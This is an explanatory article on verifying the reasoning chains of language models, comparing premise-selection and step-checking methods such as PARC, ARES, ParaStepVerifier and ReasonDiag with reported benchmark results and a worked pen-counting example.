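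Hiding earlier steps left accuracy unchanged at 51% on a task that asks for the last letters of several words joined together. Ling and colleagues suggest this is because each step in that task depends on all the previous ones, so there are no unneeded steps to hide.

The method also depends on accurate citations. One question stated that it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. ChatGPT correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the second fact, so the checker rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count this as a real reasoning error, which is fair if the aim is a rigorous proof, but it is a false alarm for someone who only wants to know how much it rained. Filtering out such chains slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers.

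### Finding the premises afterwards

Most reasoning doesn't come with numbered citations. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, have a model work out the premises of each step after the chain is finished. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, so that removing any one of them would make the step unverifiable. The question itself counts as an earlier step. Their method, PARC, works like this:

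1. Show a model the chain up to a given step and ask which earlier steps that step relies on.
2. Show the step alone and ask whether it contains a calculation error.
3. Show the step with its premises and ask whether it follows from them. The prompt tells the model to assume that the premises are correct.
4. If the step passes both checks but depends on a faulty step, label it an accumulation error. A program does this by tracing the links between steps, without asking a model.

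In the pen problem, the model can reject "4 × 12 = 46" in step 1 without any context. Steps 2, 3 and 4 pass both checks. The program then clears step 2 and labels steps 3 and 4 as accumulation errors because they inherited the mistake from step 1. Since the model is instructed to assume the premises are correct, the error in step 1 doesn't count against the valid subtraction in step 3.

For their test, they had Llama-3.1-8B solve problems from four maths datasets and selected 607 solutions. About a third reached the right answer and a third didn't. The rest were correct solutions into which GPT-4o had inserted errors. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the steps, and two of the researchers found problems with its error labels in 5 of 71 samples. The table gives accuracy at labelling each step with the full chain in view, then with only the premises that the model itself had identified:

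| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% → 64.5% | 60.2% → 54.9% | 55.1% → 59.2% | 59.5% → 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% → 81.9% | 69.8% → 75.5% | 63.5% → 72.5% | 69.5% → 76.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.9% → 69.7% | 56.3% → 66.0% | 55.9% → 65.4% | 56.3% → 68.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 63.6% → 79.4% | 65.1% → 75.6% | 63.1% → 70.3% | 65.0% → 77.4% |
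| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1% → 80.6% | 67.5% → 77.3% | 62.5% → 74.4% | 62.2% → 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% → 72.3% | 63.0% → 69.5% | 64.6% → 69.9% | 64.5% → 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% → 79.8% | 66.5% → 76.5% | 68.6% → 73.0% | 69.4% → 79.4% |

Accuracy rose in 27 of the 28 comparisons, by 2 to 17 points. However, the two setups differed in more than the amount of context. With the full chain, the model had to pick a label for each step from a list that included accumulation errors. With PARC, the model answered two simpler questions and a program found the accumulation errors.

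This bookkeeping seems to account for much of the gain. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13% to 45% on accumulation errors, but only from 48% to 55% on original errors. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 12% to 58% on accumulation errors and from 61% to 75% on original ones. Asking the two simple questions with the full chain in view would have been a cleaner test, but Mukherjee and colleagues didn't include that condition.

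Checkers also rejected more correct work when they saw less of the chain. On MATH solutions that reached the right answer, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91% to 51%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 99% to 92%. With less of the chain to see, a weak checker may reject about half of the good steps, while a strong one loses little accuracy.

### Keeping only the steps that hold up

PARC keeps a faulty step among the premises and then traces its effects on later steps. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, which instead removes doubtful steps before they can support later ones. ARES divides a chain into base claims (the facts supplied at the start) and derived claims (the steps the model adds). An entailment model, which is a prompted language model in most of the paper's tests, estimates the probability that a set of premises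 supports a claim.

A chain has hard soundness if the entailment model gives every derived claim a probability of exactly 1, given all the claims before it. The pen solution fails this test at step 1. Few arguments in ordinary language would pass, because even good evidence rarely makes a conclusion certain. For example, given that Sarah put on running shoes, stretched by the sidewalk and saw the sun setting, one might give a probability of 0.85 to "Sarah is going for an evening run".

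The probabilistic version gives each derived claim a score between 0 and 1:

τₖ = Σ_α Pr(α) · E(C_α, claim *k*)

Here α is one possible selection of earlier claims to keep, C_α is the set of claims in that selection, and E is the entailment model's probability. The score is therefore the average support for the claim over all the selections, weighted by how likely each one is. The number of selections doubles with every added claim, so ARES estimates the average by sampling:

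1. Keep each base claim with a probability set in advance.
2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the kept claims support the next derived claim, and record the answer.
3. Keep that derived claim with the same probability. If its support is 0.1, it stays in about one run in ten.
4. Continue to the end of the chain, then repeat the whole process many times and average the recorded answers for each claim.

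Suppose the entailment model gives step 1 of the pen problem a probability of 0.1, and gives valid steps 0.9 when all their premises are present and 0 when any is missing. Suppose also that ARES always keeps the base claims. Step 2 scores 0.90. Step 3 depends on step 1, which ARES keeps in a tenth of the runs, so it scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Step 4 depends on steps 2 and 3, so it scores 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.9, or about 0.07. ARES therefore rejects the three false steps (1, 3 and 4) without being given the correct number of pens.

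If step 1 had correctly said 48 and scored 0.9, the same calculation would give step 4 only 0.66. A long, sound chain can therefore score low because of small doubts at every step, unless the entailment model can infer later claims without the dropped ones. The cut-off between sound and unsound matters a great deal, and You and colleagues chose theirs using labelled examples.

### What the guarantee covers

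The "guarantee" in the paper's title concerns the sampling. For a chain with *m* derived claims, the number of runs needed is

N ≥ ln(2m / δ) / (2ε²)

With this many runs, every estimated score is within ε of its exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. For the four pen steps, setting δ and ε to 0.1 requires 220 runs, which gives at least a 90% chance that all four estimates are within 0.1 of the exact scores.

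The exact scores still depend on the entailment model's judgments. If the model gave "4 × 12 = 46" a probability of 0.9, ARES would accurately reproduce that probability and certify the false step, and more runs wouldn't correct the model's bias.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the truth of the base claims. For the rabbit proof from Entailer, "Animals have six legs" would be a base claim, and ARES would find that the rabbit's six legs follow from it. The premises therefore still have to be checked separately. ARES gives each base claim its own probability of being kept, and a checker could use the claim's isolated truth verdict as that probability. A claim about six-legged animals with a verdict of 0.05 would then survive in only one run in twenty. In their main experiments, You and colleagues used 0.95 for every base claim, so they didn't test this.

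### Long chains and natural ones

These are ARES's results with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, alongside the results of three simpler ways of using the same model. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps.

| Dataset | ARES | Each step with all earlier claims | Each step with base claims only | Whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
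| DeltaBench | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| ClaimTrees (synthetic) | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (synthetic) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

ARES did far better than the other methods on ClaimTrees, scoring at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps while the others fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Each ClaimTrees chain applies rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG", but the researchers removed one rule it needs, so everything after that point is unsound. On the more natural chains in PRMBench and DeltaBench, ARES barely beat showing the checker all the earlier claims. You et al. explain that errors there spread less and that the labels don't always mark the steps that inherit an error. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ARES had the best score only on ClaimTrees.

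Part of the lead on ClaimTrees comes from how the test defines an error. In one chain, a step uses a rule that doesn't exist to derive SG, and the next step correctly applies a real rule to SG. The checker that saw all earlier claims gave this second step a score of 1.00. The test counts that score as a mistake because the chain never established SG, but the score is correct if the question is whether the step follows from the earlier ones. PARC would also have flagged the step by tracing its premises, but You and colleagues didn't include PARC in the comparison.

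*LogicTrack* (2026) applies a similar rule while a model is still writing. Each new step may use only the given premises and verified conclusions, and a logic solver tests whether the step follows from them. In the pen problem, step 1 would have failed this test, so step 3 could not have used the number 46.

### Showing later steps too

ParaStepVerifier, a checker introduced in *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), takes the opposite approach. It shows a model the problem and all the earlier and later steps, but tells it to judge the current step only by what precedes it. The later steps are included to show where the solution is heading. This could help with a step like "Let x be the number of pens left", whose purpose becomes clear only afterwards. It is less useful for step 3 of the pen problem, because step 4's use of the number 36 is no evidence that 36 is right. Seeing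 step 4 could even make 36 seem more acceptable, much as VeriCoT's judge might favour a premise after seeing the step it supports.

The checker judges all the steps in parallel, so it can't leave out earlier steps that have failed. This matters little for its main purpose of passing or failing a whole solution. Step 1 is enough to fail the pen solution, whatever the checker decides about the rest.

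Guo and colleagues tested it on solutions to 204 mathematics problems, mostly from olympiads, with human experts as the standard. Among the 146 problems that ask for a final answer, the models reached the right one 80.1% of the time, but their reasoning was sound only 39.7% of the time. These are F1 scores for identifying flawed solutions, with and without a list of common error types in the prompt:

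| Model | Whole solution | Whole solution, error list | Step by step | Step by step, error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9% | 66.7% | 57.6% | 74.3% |
| o1-mini | 60.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 77.1% | 71.6% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 83.4% |

For three of the four models, the error list helped more than checking step by step. When models had the list, checking step by step added 6 to 8 points for the first three models in the table but less than one point for Gemini. No version of the test removed the later steps, so it can't show whether seeing them helped or hurt.

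### One step with exactly the right premises

Even when a checker sees exactly the right premises, it must still judge whether the conclusion follows from them. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, measured this ability separately with FALLACIES, a set of 4,640 single reasoning steps. Each step states its premises and conclusion in full, as in "Since Mia has 46 pens and gives away 10, therefore she has 36 left". The set covers 232 kinds of fallacy, with ten faulty steps and ten corrected ones for each.

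GPT-4 judged 87.7% of the steps correctly, averaged over types of fallacy, and most other models scored between 60% and 80%. If errors were independent, a checker with GPT-4's accuracy would judge all four steps of a solution correctly only 59% of the time. These figures describe older models and don't estimate what current ones can do.

The dataset defines a fallacy as a step that doesn't follow from its premises, not one that is factually wrong. But the prompt asked only whether the step was "correct", which could mean either valid or factually true. In at least one case, GPT-4 correctly accepted a valid step with a false premise. The step assumed that nobody can hear without a pinna (the outer part of the ear) and concluded that a person who lacks one is deaf.

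Extra context usually made the judgments worse, even when it was relevant. When Hong and colleagues told the models which fallacy to look for and defined it, 14 of 19 models became less accurate. Llama2-70B's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 55.4%, while GPT-4's barely changed.

### The costs of selecting premises

Leaving out a premise can make a valid step look wrong. If a checker sees step 4 of the pen problem without step 2, it can't tell where the £2 comes from. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B found 96 to 98% of the premises and GPT-4o 90 to 94%, but Qwen 2.5 7B found only 60 to 73%. The reasoning chains in those tests contained about 11 references to premises on average. If a model finds each one 97% of the time, independently, it finds all 11 in about 72% of chains, compared with 31% if it finds each one 90% of the time.

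A selector can include extra steps to avoid missing a premise. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that an extra premise doesn't stop a checker from verifying a step, but Ling and colleagues' results show that irrelevant premises can lower the checker's accuracy. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked GPT-4o about each pair of steps separately, it found 99% of the premises in correct GSM8K solutions, up from 94%. But the share of its selections that were correct fell from 89% to 75%, often because it included steps that mattered only indirectly. The number of questions also grows with the square of the chain's length.

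The selector is itself a language model that reads the chain, so the full context still has an influence, but at an earlier stage. An early error or a confident phrase could affect which steps the selector picks, and the checker would have no way to notice. Chain-of-Verification has a similar weakness because the model writes its questions after seeing the draft, even when it answers them separately.

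For strong models, errors in selecting premises seem to matter less than errors in judging the steps. GPT-4o labelled steps on GSM8K about equally well with the premises it selected (79.8%) and with the reference premises (78.7%). On MetaMathQA, the reference premises raised accuracy from 79.4% to 82.9%. But o1-preview chose the reference premises after reading the full solutions, so they may share some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

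When a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, a checker can look for a missing premise instead of rejecting the step. The VeriCoT system of Feng and colleagues generates several candidate premises and discards any that contradict what the chain has already established. A false premise can still pass this test if it is consistent with the chain, so each new premise also needs a truth check.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of check in a system called ReasonDiag. The system looks up factual claims on the web and uses a logic solver to test whether each step follows from its premises, which it selects the way PARC does. In the paper's example, a search can correct the claim that the Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992 (it was 1990), while the solver checks whether "2025 − 1992" follows from that claim.

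On 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 long reasoning traces, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. Premise selection causes some of ReasonDiag's false alarms. By design, the solver also rejects any step with an unstated assumption, and the system flags a factual claim if the search finds conflicting evidence or no evidence. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a person reviews the flags, but the system would be a poor way to decide automatically which proofs to discard.

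Selecting what the checker sees looks more promising for long proofs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a mathematical proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The checker sees one module at a time, along with the premises and conclusions of any earlier results that module uses. It assumes those results are correct but must confirm that their premises hold. In one olympiad proof, an early lemma showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later module used the lemma as if it proved that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, and the checker caught the error.

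With GPT-5.4 mini, the modular method and a judge that saw the whole proof each found about 90% of the errors in olympiad-level proofs, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. It also found more of the known errors in research papers, which are longer and harder. The gain doesn't come from selection alone, because another model reviews the reported errors and can ignore trivial ones, such as typos.

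Rewriting a solution can also alter it. A model that turns the pen solution into modules might silently change 46 to 48, and the checker would then approve a solution that differs from the original. To guard against this, Barkallah and colleagues include an optional step in which a model compares the rewritten proof with the original and corrects any differences before checking begins.
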